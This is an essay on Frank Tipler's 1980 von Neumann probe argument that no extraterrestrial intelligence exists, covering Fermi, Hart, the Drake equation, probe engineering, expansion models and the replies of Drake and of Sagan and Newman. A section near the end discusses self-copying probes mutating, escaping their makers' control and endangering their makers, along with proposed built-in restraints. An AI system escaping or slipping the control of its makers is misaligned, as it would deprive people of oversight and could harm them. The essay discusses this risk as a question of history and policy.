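# Tipler's von Neumann probe argument that extraterrestrial intelligence does not exist

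## What Tipler argued in 1980

Since about 1960 astronomers have looked for intelligent life on other worlds mainly by listening for radio signals, an effort called SETI (search for extraterrestrial intelligence). In 1980 Frank Tipler, an American mathematical physicist, published a paper in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* arguing that no other intelligent species exists in our galaxy. He claimed that any species able to send radio messages between stars could also build a spacecraft that copies itself from the raw material it finds on arrival. The copies would fly on and copy themselves in turn, and within 300 million years they would have visited every star in the galaxy, which is more than ten billion years old. Because no such craft is here, Tipler concluded that no other species has ever been able to send one.

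Tipler did not claim the argument's central idea as his own. In *A Brief History of the Extraterrestrial Intelligence concept* (1981), he traced it to Bernard de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds*, a French best-seller of 1686. Fontenelle suggests to a marchioness that the inhabitants of the Moon may fly better than we do. She objects, "The people of the Moon would therefore have come to us before now." Fontenelle replies that they may still be practising.

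### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

The modern discussion usually starts with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory, probably in the summer of 1950, where everybody was. His companions laughed because they understood that he meant extraterrestrials. Eric Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985), collected letters from the three who were still alive. Only Herbert York remembered any reasoning behind the question. In York's account, Fermi estimated how likely Earth-like planets were, how likely life was to arise on them and then to produce something like humans, and how long high technology would probably last, and concluded that "we ought to have been visited long ago and many times over". York also remembered Fermi suggesting that perhaps nobody had come because interstellar flight is impossible or never worth the effort, or because civilizations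 die too soon. York told Jones that he was much hazier about this part and that Jones should probably discount it.

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Michael Hart (1975) began from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He sorted the possible explanations, other than that nobody else exists, into four kinds and argued against each: space travel is infeasible, the others chose not to come, they have not had time, or they came and did not stay. On feasibility, he calculated that a nuclear-powered ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have to set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which he thought modest. On time, he imagined colonists settling the hundred nearest stars and their colonies sending out expeditions of their own, so that the settled region grows as a sphere. Without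 pauses, the colonists cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years; if each colony waits about as long as a voyage lasts before sending out the next, the figure roughly doubles. Even if a species needs 2 million years to fill the galaxy, the galaxy is about 5,000 times older than that. If others were still on their way, the first starfaring species would have taken 5,000 of these periods to appear and the second (ourselves) less than one more.

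Most of the rival explanations concerned motive, and Hart objected that a motive could explain Fact A only if it held for every species in the galaxy at every stage of its history. A taste for spiritual contemplation, for example, might explain why the inhabitants of one star stayed at home during one particular millennium, but not why every species always did. Hart allowed that a few civilizations that never took up space travel might exist, but he thought their number was small and possibly zero, and he called an extensive radio search "probably a waste of time and money".

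### The Drake equation

Hart was writing against an optimistic consensus, and the usual tool of that consensus was a formula by the radio astronomer Frank Drake. It estimates the number $N$ of civilizations in the galaxy that we might now hear from:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

- $R_*$ is the average number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- $f_p$ is the fraction of stars with planets.
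- $n_e$ is the average number of planets suitable for life in each such system.
- $f_l$ is the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins.
- $f_i$ is the fraction of those on which intelligence evolves.
- $f_c$ is the fraction of those on which somebody develops radio communication.
- $L$ is the average lifetime of a communicating civilization, in years.

*Extraterrestrial intelligence*, an exchange in Physics Today in March 1982, included readers' letters and a reply from Tipler. In it, Leonard Ornstein, a professor of pathology, listed Drake's own estimates. For the first six factors, Drake gave one star a year, ½, 2, 1, 1 and 1. These multiply to one, so the number of civilizations equals their average lifetime in years. If they last a million years, there are a million of them. This result depends almost entirely on the last three factors, which Drake set at one. He thought that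 life arises wherever it can, and that the growth of brains in the fossil record shows intelligence to be its normal outcome. Ornstein considered this a physicist's view of evolution. His own guesses for life and intelligence, which he called somewhat facetious, made the chance of finding anyone a trillion times smaller. Neither man could show the other to be wrong, because they had only one inhabited planet as evidence.

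### Machines in place of colonists

Tipler's argument replaced crewed ships with von Neumann machines, which can build anything for which they have instructions and materials, including copies of themselves. Hart had assumed living colonists, who would have to be fed and kept sane and alive for the length of a voyage. His paper mentions robots in only one sentence, as a possible crew for a ship full of frozen embryos.

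The name comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s and early 1950s that such a machine is possible in theory. His design uses its plan twice. One part of the machine reads the instructions and builds what they describe, while another copies the instructions without interpreting them and passes the copy to the new machine. The plan therefore doesn't have to contain a plan of itself, which would in turn have to contain another, and so on without end. Living cells do much the same with their DNA, and Tipler remarked that a human being is already a universal constructor, specialised for the surface of the Earth.

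Von Neumann proved that a machine can copy itself in an idealised world of cells on a grid, which shows that self-copying is logically possible but leaves open whether anyone could build such a machine. The physicist Jonathan Katz raised this problem in Physics Today. He wrote that life shows self-copying things exist, but that nobody knows whether they can exist in a significantly simpler or smaller form, and that Tipler's argument requires machines "capable of turning rocks into rockets". Katz was right that von Neumann's theorem doesn't resolve this. To argue that such machines could be built, Tipler relied on computer experts, who he said expected a self-copying machine with human-level intelligence within a hundred years.

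If the machine can be built, it changes Hart's argument in two ways. First, the senders have to build only the first few probes (spacecraft carrying von Neumann machines), because the probes build all later ones from material in asteroids and comets. Second, the probes keep spreading even after the civilization that launched them has died out, whereas Hart's wave of colonists depends on societies that keep wanting to expand.

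### The argument in four premises

Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of the 1980 paper, moves between astronomy, economics and biology, but the reasoning comes down to this:

1. A species able to communicate by radio across interstellar space has rockets at least as good as ours, and has or will soon have a von Neumann machine of human-level intelligence.
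2. Probes carrying such machines could reach the whole galaxy in under 300 million years.
3. At least one group within such a species would launch them.
4. No such probe is in the solar system.

It follows that no such species has arisen in the galaxy early enough for its probes to have reached us.

The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to deny a premise. Tipler supported his claim about the speed of the expansion with a flight plan based on the rockets of his own day. He argued that a civilization would launch probes because almost any motive for sending radio signals is also a motive for sending a probe. He inferred the absence of probes from the lack of any visible trace of them.

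Tipler defended the premise about technology with his opponents' own principle. SETI's advocates invoke a "principle of mediocrity", which holds that our own development is typical. Without it, they have no reason to expect that anyone else has discovered radio. Tipler argued that they must then also grant that other species have rockets, which people on Earth were building some 600 years before anyone suspected that radio waves exist. They must grant computers too, because the proposed radio searches required very advanced data processing. This argument works well for technology we already have, but less well for the self-copying machine, which we did not have in 1980. For that, Tipler had to assume that another species would have whatever our experts believed to be possible, and the principle of mediocrity supports this assumption only to the extent that the experts' forecast is reliable.

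### The probability bound

Hart had stopped at the conclusion that other civilizations are very few or none. Tipler wanted a number, and he got it by running the Drake equation backwards. Leave out the rate of star formation and the lifetime $L$, and the five remaining factors give the probability that a given star system produces a communicating species:

$$P = f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c$$

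For the last factor, Tipler counted only species that try to communicate within about five billion years of life beginning on their planet, roughly the time it has taken on Earth. He pointed out that everyone who uses the Drake equation tacitly applies the same limit. If species typically needed thirty billion years, we would be alone for that reason, and the equation would not show this.

To the five billion years add 300 million for the probes to spread. Every star older than 5.3 billion years has then had time both to produce a civilization and to let its probes arrive here. Tipler put the age of the galaxy at 11 to 18 billion years and estimated the number of such stars, which he also called $N$, at about $10^{11}$, much the same as the number of all the stars in the galaxy. None of them sent anything. The chance per star should therefore be no more than about one in $N$:

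$$P \le \frac{1}{N} \approx 10^{-11}$$

Astronomers can measure the first two factors in $P$, at least in principle. Tipler took the values then customary, $f_p$ between 0.1 and 1 and $n_e$ equal to 1. Dividing $10^{-11}$ by the lower value of $f_p$ leaves

$$f_l \, f_i \, f_c \le 10^{-10}$$

for the biological and social factors together, the three that Drake had set at one apiece. Multiply $P$ by the $10^{11}$ stars in the galaxy and the expected number of communicating civilizations is at most one, which is us. The attraction of the method is plain. Biologists and astronomers had been trading guesses about the evolution of intelligence, and here was a way to limit the answer by looking around the solar system.

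An old star counts as a failed attempt only if it had about as good a chance as the Sun, so Tipler had to assume that stars and planets formed under roughly constant conditions over the galaxy's history. This assumption could fail because rocky planets consist of heavy elements, which stars have to make first. Tipler answered that very massive stars had produced a large share of these elements within the galaxy's first 100 million years and that their abundance had only about doubled since. He admitted that it could not be determined from theory whether the mix of large and small stars had changed over time, or how strongly the formation of Earth-like planets depends on heavy elements. But he saw no evidence of a great change in either, and he assumed only that conditions had not varied by more than a factor of five. If only one old star in ten had been fit to have a planet like ours, $N$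 would fall to $10^{10}$ and the limit on $P$ would rise to $10^{-10}$, which is still very small.

### Willburn's objection

Tipler (1981) published a short version of the argument, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, as a guest comment in the April 1981 issue of *Physics Today*. John Willburn, of the US Army Electronic Proving Ground in Arizona, made the most direct attack on the arithmetic in a letter the magazine printed the following March. Willburn wrote that one in $N$ is the chance of picking the right star on the first try if exactly one star among $N$ has produced a civilization, not the chance that any given star produces one. Tipler could equate the two only by assuming that there is a single civilization, so the final step, in which $P$ times $N$ equals one, only restates that assumption. Willburn suggested supposing "that many more than one civilization had evolved",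 in which case the bound disappears.

Tipler replied that we don't have to sample stars one at a time. If his premises hold, a civilization anywhere among the $N$ stars would already have contacted us through a probe, so the chance of finding it is 1. The lack of contact is therefore equivalent to having sampled all $N$ systems and found no civilization in any of them. He added that $N$ should strictly include only those old systems that could have evolved intelligence in the time available.

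Tipler has the stronger case on the charge of circularity. Drawing $N$ times without success is evidence about the chance of success. If that chance were $1/N$ per star, and the stars were independent of one another, we would find complete silence about 37 per cent of the time. At $3/N$ we would find it 5 per cent of the time, and at $10/N$ about once in 20,000. The limit is therefore uncertain by a factor of a few, which makes Tipler's "at most" slightly too strong, but he did not assume the order of magnitude.

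Willburn also objected in passing that the argument concerns only civilizations that wish to communicate with probes, and that this "is not quite the same thing" as being alone. Tipler's reply does not answer this objection. The absence of probes is evidence about the chance that a star produces a civilization that launches self-copying probes. That chance is the probability that the star produces a civilization at all, multiplied by the release probability, $q$, the chance that a given civilization ever launches them. Tipler's third premise in effect sets $q$ at 1. If only one civilization in a thousand launches probes, about a thousand could have arisen in the galaxy and the absence of probes would be no surprise. Another correspondent, the plasma physicist Michael Gerver, went further. He could easily believe that fewer than one species in $10^{10}$ would fund a project with no return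 for ten thousand years, in which case every habitable planet in the galaxy might have its own intelligent species.

The same gap appears in a fallback argument that Tipler offered. He supposed that every species loses interest or destroys itself before it can build a von Neumann machine, so that $L$ is at most 100 years. Tipler then took an estimate of Carl Sagan's that he considered optimistic, one new communicating civilization every ten years, and calculated that ten would exist at any one time. He treated this as practically the same result as one. It may be for somebody hoping to pick up a signal, but at that rate the galaxy would produce a billion civilizations over ten billion years, which is very different from producing only one.

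### Reception

On 30 July 1981, Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who gave out a "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful public spending, moved to bar NASA from using its budget to develop ways of analysing radio signals for signs of intelligence. NASA had spent half a million dollars on this in 1980 and had a budget of a million for 1981. Cosmic Search's *Letters* (1982) reprinted his speech. Besides objecting to the expense, Proxmire argued that "there is an excellent chance that extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist", citing Tipler and summarising the short version of his argument in *Physics Today*. The floor managers of both parties accepted the amendment without a debate. Cosmic Search's editor jokingly raised the objection about $q$, replying that any civilization with a Proxmire of its own would never have launched its probes, so the senator's own conduct was a reason to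 doubt the argument he relied on.

In Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*, Tarter, a SETI astronomer, recalled that NASA restored the money in 1983 and that Proxmire dropped his opposition after Sagan talked to him. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler still inferred from the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth that there are none in our part of the galaxy.

By then most people knew the problem as the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between expecting many civilizations and seeing no sign of them. Gray (2016) objected to the name in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*. Fermi published nothing on the subject. The earliest printed use of the phrase Gray could find was from 1977, 27 years after the lunch and two years after Hart's paper, in an article that immediately gave Hart's answer. Gray proposed the name "Hart-Tipler argument"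 for the inference that nobody else exists because nobody else is here.

Gray makes a strong case about who first published the inference, but a weaker one about what Fermi thought. He says Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never doubted that extraterrestrials exist, and he relies on the part of York's letter that York had told Jones to discount. His excerpt also omits the sentence before it, in which Fermi calculates that we should have had visitors many times over, which is half of the paradox. *The Origin of the 'Fermi Paradox'* (2018) is more cautious, and describes the history of the question as now fairly straightforward but the history of the paradox as far from straightforward.

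Gray also denied that there is any paradox. Hart and Tipler assume that extraterrestrials exist, deduce that they would be here, observe that they are not, and reject the assumption. This refutes the assumption only if every other step in the deduction is true, and Gray considered some of those steps unproven, including that interstellar travel is feasible and that travellers would fill the galaxy quickly.

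## Whether probes could cross the galaxy in time

In 1980, Tipler tried to settle whether interstellar travel is feasible and whether travellers would fill the galaxy quickly. He used a flight plan that required no better rockets than those of his day.

### The flight plan

In Tipler's plan, the payload consists of a von Neumann machine, an engine for braking at the destination, and a solar sail or electric engine for moving about once there. A chemical rocket carries it to Jupiter, whose gravity swings it back towards the Sun. It falls inward, gathers speed and fires its engine at the closest point. Tipler took the manoeuvre from the rocket engineer Maxwell Hunter. It works because a burn adds more energy to a craft that is already moving fast. If the craft is moving at about the local escape speed $v_e$ and the burn adds $\Delta v$, it leaves the solar system at

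$$v_\infty = \sqrt{(v_e + \Delta v)^2 - v_e^2}$$

At four solar radii from the Sun's centre, the escape speed is about 309 km/s, so a burn of only 13 km/s there lets the craft leave the Solar System at about 90 km/s. That is 3 × 10⁻⁴ of the speed of light, or five times the speed of the Voyager probes.

At this speed the nearest stars are more than 10,000 years away. The probe has to repair itself on the way, and it needs very accurate guidance because the stars drift at similar speeds. On arrival it brakes, finds an asteroid or comet and starts mining. Some asteroids are mostly iron and nickel, and others are rich in hydrocarbons. Tipler expected every star to have such debris, even a double star without planets. The probe builds copies of itself and its rocket and launches them at the nearest stars. Then it explores the system and reports home.

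Braking is the hard part for a chemical rocket, because the mass at launch grows exponentially with the speed that the engine has to add or remove. With the best chemical fuels, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.5 km/s, a craft has to start with about 800 times its final mass to shed 30 km/s, and about 500 million times to shed 90 km/s. A probe arriving at 90 km/s therefore has to run the launch manoeuvre backwards, diving past the star and firing its engine there, rather than stopping in the outer part of the system. In his 1982 reply in Physics Today, Tipler planned to brake in the outer part of the system, but from a cruising speed of only 30 km/s.

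Project Daedalus, a study by the British Interplanetary Society, described a faster rocket, powered by fusion, that would fly past another star at 16 per cent of the speed of light. At launch it would weigh 150 times as much as its payload. Stopping at the destination would square that ratio, to about 20,000. Tipler put the cost of such a craft at $140 trillion, nearly all of it for fuel.

To avoid the expense of launching fast probes, Tipler proposed sending only their design. A slow, cheap probe would carry it to the nearest star, where it would build and fuel fast probes from local material. Their descendants would do the same at every later stop. The senders would pay only for the slow probes, and Tipler thought three would be enough to make failure very unlikely, but they would wait more than 10,000 years for any news.

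### How fast the probes spread

Each step outward takes one flight and one period of construction. If $d$ is the distance between stars, $v$ the cruising speed and $t$ the construction time, the explored region grows at

$$\frac{d}{d/v + t}$$

In his fast case, Tipler assumes that stars are 5 light years apart, probes travel at 0.05 of light speed and construction takes 100 years. The flight also takes 100 years, so the probes advance 5 light years every 200 years and cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in 4 million years. Because flight and construction take equally long, doubling the rocket's speed would shorten the total time by only a quarter. With present rockets the flight takes nearly 17,000 years, so increasing the construction time from 100 to 1,000 years would lengthen the total by only about 5 per cent.

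Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, applied the same formula to a different plan, in which probes fly at 1% of light speed. The first probes go to stars within about 20 light years, but their descendants travel up to 100 light years at a time, so they stop to build copies far less often.

| Case | Distance per flight (light years) | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Flight time (years) | Construction time (years) | Time to cross 100,000 light years |
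|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipler, present rockets | 5 | 0.0003 | 16,700 | 100 | 335 million years |
| Tipler's 1982 reply | 5 | 0.0001 | 50,000 | 100 | 1 billion years |
| Tipler, fast probes | 5 | 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 4 million years |
| Fast probes, slow construction | 5 | 0.1 | 50 | 1,000 | 21 million years |
| Barlow | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11 million years |

The crossing time in the second row is longer than the 300 million years Tipler claimed, because the probe he defended in 1982 flies at a third of the speed he originally assumed. This weakens his argument only slightly. He needed stars old enough for a civilization to have developed and its probes to have arrived, and allowing a billion years for travel instead of 300 million rules out few of them.

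Whether probes copy themselves affects exploration time more than how fast they fly. Barlow estimated 10 million years for probes that copy themselves. He compared this with a simulation by Rasmus Bjørk in which probes fly ten times as fast but do not copy themselves, and exploration takes about 100 million years.

Some later figures need more care, because distance usually limits the pace of expansion more than the number of copies does. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial introducing a journal issue on the subject, cites the space engineer Alex Ellery's estimate of 24 generations over about a million years. Tripling 24 times would produce 280 billion probes, enough for every star. But at 5 light years a flight, they would get only 120 light years from home. Spanning the galaxy in 24 generations would require flights of thousands of light years each.

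### Drake's objection to the cost

Frank Drake replied to Tipler in Physics Today that such arguments assume "the possible to be the inevitable". A probe would have to carry fuel to stop and a mining and manufacturing plant able to work on unpredictable surfaces, and Drake thought it would weigh at least hundreds of tons. He could not imagine anyone paying for a result 100,000 years away. He could defend a wait of about a century at most, which implies traveling at a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, the probe's kinetic energy is about 10²¹ joules. If a tenth of the energy spent becomes kinetic energy, the mission needs 10²² joules, as much as the United States then produced in 100 years.

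Tipler accepted the figure of 10²¹ joules but denied that the energy had to be priced as electricity on Earth. A fast probe would run on small thermonuclear explosions, and he thought Drake had overestimated the cost by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Even on Tipler's estimate, a probe that could stop would cost about $100 trillion. He argued that the price of raw materials relative to wages had been falling exponentially for two centuries, and that if this continued for another 400 years, the probe would cost $100 billion, half the American defence budget of 1982. That is a long way to extend a trend, but he did not need to, because in his own plan the first machine builds the fast probes elsewhere.

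Tipler also estimated the cost of a slow probe, assuming a payload of 1,000 tons. A launch from the Earth's surface would need 1,000 times this mass to reach 30 km/s and another factor of 100 for the fuel to stop, or 100 million tons in all. A launch from the outer solar system would need a tenth as much. He applied the price of petrol to the whole mass and arrived at $3 billion to $30 billion. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the cost of building the rocket, which at 100 million tons would weigh as much as 30,000 of the Saturn V rockets that took astronauts to the Moon. Tipler could leave this out only because he expected the senders to have settled their own solar system already and to own self-copying machines for other reasons. Such machines may well make the rocket cheap, but $30 billion is far too low without them.

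Drake (1985) later extended the energy argument to colonists in search of living space. Moving a kilogram to another star at a tenth of light speed takes about 7 million times as much energy as moving it to a colony in orbit near home, and he raised this to 100 million to allow for braking and other losses. This is a good reason not to send surplus population to the stars, but it is a weaker objection to probes, and Drake allowed that civilizations might launch scientific missions at enormous cost. He thought a few such missions would leave the galaxy unsettled, which is true of ordinary spacecraft, but one mission is enough if the craft copies itself.

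### Whether anyone can build the machine

The answer therefore depends on Jonathan Katz's objection that nobody knows how to make a machine that turns rocks into rockets. In his letter to Physics Today, Katz added that no existing machine was at all intelligent, or any closer to reproducing itself than an abacus. He distrusted the experts' forecast of a hundred years because it was long enough that "one won't be around to be proven wrong". He also guessed that the smallest self-sustaining colony in space would need 100,000 people, a thousand times as many as an enthusiast might guess. If he was right, the smallest thing able to copy itself in space may be something like an industrial city.

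A self-copying probe must be able to make all of its own parts, and all the tools for making them, out of what it finds. Engineers call this requirement closure. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas carried out the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-copying interstellar probe in 1979 and 1980, before Tipler took up the idea. Barlow puts the mass of Freitas's probe, with fuel, at about 10 million tons, and its factory builds one new probe every 500 years. In Barlow's own version, robots gather material, a slow assembler turns it into parts for a factory, and the factory makes the next set of robots and assemblers.

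Nobody has built a self-replicating probe, though some of the parts now exist. Ellery (2019), in *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, reported that his group in Ottawa had almost completely 3D-printed an electric motor from types of material that should be available around any star, and had found a way to print the circuitry of a neural network. He avoids components that need a large industry to make them. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* describes his plan to build the machines around electric motors and vacuum tubes, the bulky predecessors of transistors. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, adds a power source, arguing that a probe could use lunar material to build a nuclear reactor like those in Britain's early Magnox stations, which ran on natural uranium. He calls self-copying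 technology imminent. The printed motor is real progress towards self-replication, but it is a long way from a machine that mines the metal, prints the motor and then prints another printer.

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimated that a small spacecraft could copy about 70 per cent of itself by mass with current or nearly current technology. Their proposed craft weighs less than 100 kg. It scoops up asteroid material with a robotic arm, mixes metal powder with an organic binder and prints structures, antennas and the mechanical parts of its own arm and printer. It brings its chips, sensors, solar cells, wiring and lasers from Earth, because the machines that make these are too heavy and complex for it to copy. Borgue and Hein thought the craft could fly within ten years and would be cheaper to launch than ordinary probes after about 17 copies.

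Tipler's argument needs the missing 30 per cent, because if a probe carries chips for only 20 descendants, the expansion stops once they are used up. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that partial copying, repair, scavenging and modular spares would be enough without full self-copying, with mature outposts launching new probes from time to time. This can work for a while, but for the expansion to continue across the galaxy, each outpost has to be able to make whatever its probes cannot, so the outpost as a whole still has to achieve closure.

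Power is another unsolved problem. Borgue and Hein's probe runs on sunlight, so it cannot work between the stars. A reactor would need uranium or thorium, and asteroids contain well under one part per million of these. The Moon has more, but a probe that lands there needs a much stronger engine to leave. No one has shown that a computer's memory would survive a flight of thousands of years, either.

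Tipler thought the main obstacle was computing, not rocketry. Borgue and Hein still put AI among the main obstacles in 2020, since no system of the time could run a mine and a factory unattended. AI systems in 2026 carry out long technical projects with little supervision, so much of that obstacle has gone, and Katz's remark about intelligence no longer holds. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) singles out designing a probe to suit whatever is available in a particular star system as the main challenge for the probe's AI, and this looks much less remote than it did. But Tipler's "computer technology" also included the factory that the AI would run, which does not yet exist.

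For the argument about extraterrestrials, it does not matter much whether we need another 50 years or another 500, because others could have had a head start of billions of years. It matters only whether closure is possible in something a rocket can carry. Katz's doubt about this has weakened but remains.

### Models in which the expansion slows or stops

Other critics granted the ships and disputed the pace. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, a report that led to their 1981 paper in the journal *Icarus*, treated colonists as a population that spreads by diffusion, as animals spread into new territory. Each world can support only so many people, and emigration rises with crowding. The simplest equation with these features is

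$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \tau} = \gamma\,p(1-p) + \nabla\cdot(D\,p\,\nabla p)$$

Here $p$ is the population as a fraction of what the local worlds can support, $\tau$ is time, $\gamma$ is the population growth rate and $D$ measures how readily people move. In the solution, settlement spreads as a wave at a speed of $\sqrt{\gamma D/2}$, so cutting the growth rate to a hundredth slows the wave to a tenth, however fast the ships are.

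According to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019), Newman and Sagan could reproduce the results of Eric Jones, whose simulated wave of colonization moved at 6 per cent of the speed of the ships. But with the low population growth rates they considered reasonable, filling the galaxy took about as long as the galaxy has existed, or longer. Newman and Sagan argued that a civilization must keep its population growth low to last, and that it then has little reason to settle its neighbours. They also expected any phase of colonization to end, and calculated that if it lasts less than 3 million years, we should not expect anyone to have colonized the Earth.

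This result depends on crowding as the motive for leaving, which Drake's energy figures make doubtful even for people. It does not apply to probes, which copy themselves on arrival, whether or not the system is full, and send the copies outward on purpose. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, makes this distinction between exploration and diffusion, and complains that later modellers, citing Sagan and Newman's objections, left self-copying probes out altogether.

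In 1998 Geoffrey Landis proposed a model in which the expansion can leave parts of the galaxy uncolonized. His colonists can travel only a limited distance, and some colonies permanently stop colonizing. The model uses percolation theory, which also describes how liquid seeps through porous rock. On a cubic grid, where each site has six neighbours, the expansion always dies out if fewer than about 31 per cent of colonies keep colonizing. A little above that threshold it can continue for ever, but it leaves large empty regions behind colonies that have stopped, and the Earth could be in one of them.

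The threshold depends on how many neighbours are within reach. Barlow objects that each launching site would send out many more probes than a grid of this kind allows, and that probes at neighbouring sites would detect an unexplored region and send more probes to it. In a random scatter of stars, an expansion can reach almost everywhere once each launching site has about four others in range. About 15,000 stars lie within 100 light years of the Earth, so with Barlow's probes it would be enough for one site in several thousand to keep launching. Landis's holes are therefore very unlikely if the probes have a long range, though they are plausible for colonists who can barely reach the next star.

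Both models keep the stars still. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues let them move, at an average of 30 km/s relative to one another, and simulated boxes of 10,000 settleable systems. Their probes have a maximum range, typically 10 light years, and can settle only a fraction $f$ of systems, because a generally habitable world may still be unsuitable for a particular species. If suitable systems are close enough together, settlement spreads at nearly the speed of the probes. If they are too far apart, colonists wait until a suitable star drifts into range. Expansion would stall if the stars were fixed, but moving stars carry it along, the fastest at about 100 km/s. Settlement therefore needs at most about 300 million years to cross the galaxy, however slow the probes are. This agrees with Tipler's figure by coincidence, because the fastest stars move at about the speed of his rocket.

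Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues did find another way to leave the Earth alone. Suppose that settlements die out after an average lifetime $T_s$, and that each launches a successful new one every $T_l$ years while there are empty systems to settle. The fraction of suitable systems occupied at any time then settles at

$$X = 1 - \frac{T_l}{T_s}$$

If 3 per cent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, about two-thirds of the suitable systems are occupied at any moment. Even so, a given suitable system has roughly a 10 per cent chance of having gone unvisited for the last million years. In some simulations the settlements survived only in clusters that kept resettling one another, and in one of these that chance was 89 per cent. So the galaxy could be inhabited now without anyone having come here recently.

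For a machine that needs only a comet or an asteroid, $f$ is close to 1 instead of 0.03. Another target is then nearly always within 10 light years, and the interval between launches falls from hundreds of thousands of years to the time needed to build a probe. Unless the machines wear out almost as fast as they copy themselves, $X$ is practically 1, and a gap of a million years becomes extremely unlikely.

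A shared instruction to stop could still halt all the probes. Barlow proposes that the outposts nearest home send a signal every century to check whether to continue, and that all copying end if no answer comes for a thousand years. Unlike Tipler's probes, these would stop copying if their makers lost interest, so the makers would have to keep answering for about 10 million years for probes to reach every star.

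## Sagan and Newman's reply: whether anyone would release the probes

Even if probes can cross the galaxy, some civilization has to want to send them. Tipler argued that almost any reason for sending radio signals is a better reason for sending a probe. A radio search can find only species that use radio, and a search that finds nothing may have used the wrong frequency. A probe can find a species that has never built a transmitter, then build something impossible to miss in that species' sky. Tipler's example was a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across, in the English text reprinted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026).

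Tipler also considered the first species in the galaxy to search for other intelligent life. It might send signals for thousands or millions of years without an answer, whereas probes would report on other star systems within 100 to 10,000 years whether or not anyone lived there. Early in the twentieth century, when many people believed in Martians, the astronomer W. H. Pickering proposed signalling to them with a giant mirror. Tipler remarked that if we had relied on mirrors alone, we would know very little about Mars.

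The physicist Philip Morrison had conceded that two species in radio contact might one day make a single voyage, just to show it could be done. Tipler thought one voyage was enough, because a craft travelling that far alone would have to repair itself and think for itself, which would practically make it a von Neumann machine. On a trip of more than 100 light years, stopping to make copies would add at most a tenth to the journey, and the copies could explore the rest of the galaxy.

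Tipler's broadest argument, drawn from biology, was that all living things disperse into new surroundings because natural selection favours those that do. He expected at least some group within any intelligent species to do the same. Eric Jones and Barham Smith, in their letter to Physics Today, doubted that a product of evolution would "gift the Galaxy to a swarm of sentient machines" when it could go itself. Tipler's paper addressed this objection by suggesting that the probe could carry its makers' genetic information, synthesise a fertilised egg on arrival and have robots bring up the children. The species would then survive the death of its own star or a nuclear war.

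### The fear of losing control

In the same issue of Physics Today, Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, gave a reason not to launch the probes. Cosmic rays would alter their instructions, and they would mutate as living things do. They might compete with their makers for raw materials, or a malfunctioning one might return home and destroy the biosphere. Benford thought that a society able to plan a thousand-year research programme would consider these risks before launching.

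In 1980, Tipler had already considered the risk that probes might escape their makers' control, and he gave three answers. The makers could build the restraints so deeply into the copying program that a probe that lost them could not copy itself. They could also have the probes set up colonies of the makers' species, which would destroy any probe that escaped control. Or they could accept the loss of control. Tipler considered a von Neumann machine of human intelligence to be a person made of metal. He expected civilizations that had extended rights to more and more of their own members to extend them to such machines too, and to regard the machines as heirs.

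A species without such tolerance, he added, would probably not regard flesh-and-blood aliens as people either. It might launch probes to claim the galaxy before those aliens did, or it might avoid all contact. Tipler's calculation covered only species that try to communicate, so he could leave out a species that avoids contact. But that species would still exist, so his title claims more than his argument supports.

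The second answer is the weakest, because the colonies depend on the same machines they are supposed to control. The third is sound but will appeal only to some civilizations. Later debate centred on the first.

### What unchecked copying would do

The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). The title refers to what they saw as Tipler's readiness to believe that we are unique. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they argued that self-copying probes, once released, would consume a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw materials and endanger everyone, including their makers. Any civilization able to build the probes would see this and decide not to, so their absence would be a sign of prudence.

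The growth they feared is easy to calculate. Starting from the 1,000-ton payload that Tipler assumed in 1982, matching the mass of the galaxy takes about 120 doublings:

$$\log_2 \frac{2\times10^{42}\ \text{kg}}{10^{6}\ \text{kg}} \approx 120$$

Most of that mass is dark matter, hydrogen and helium, but counting only the heavier elements reduces the number of doublings only to about 110. With Tipler's slow rockets, each doubling takes about 17,000 years, including the flight and the construction that follows, so 120 doublings would take 2 million years.

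But the probes couldn't keep doubling at that rate. In 2 million years, a wave of probes that advances 5 light years at a time gets only 600 light years from home, and that region contains about 3 million of the galaxy's 100 billion stars. Once the probes have used up the material behind them, only those at the edge can keep copying themselves. Converting the galaxy therefore takes at least as long as crossing it, which is about 300 million years with slow rockets and 4 million with fast ones.

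This correction barely weakens Sagan and Newman's argument, since even 300 million years is short compared with the age of the galaxy. But it suggests that the danger is greatest within a single star system, where no long flights slow the copying. If the number of machines doubled every 100 years, a 1,000-ton machine and its copies would equal the mass of our asteroid belt after about 51 doublings, or about 5,000 years.

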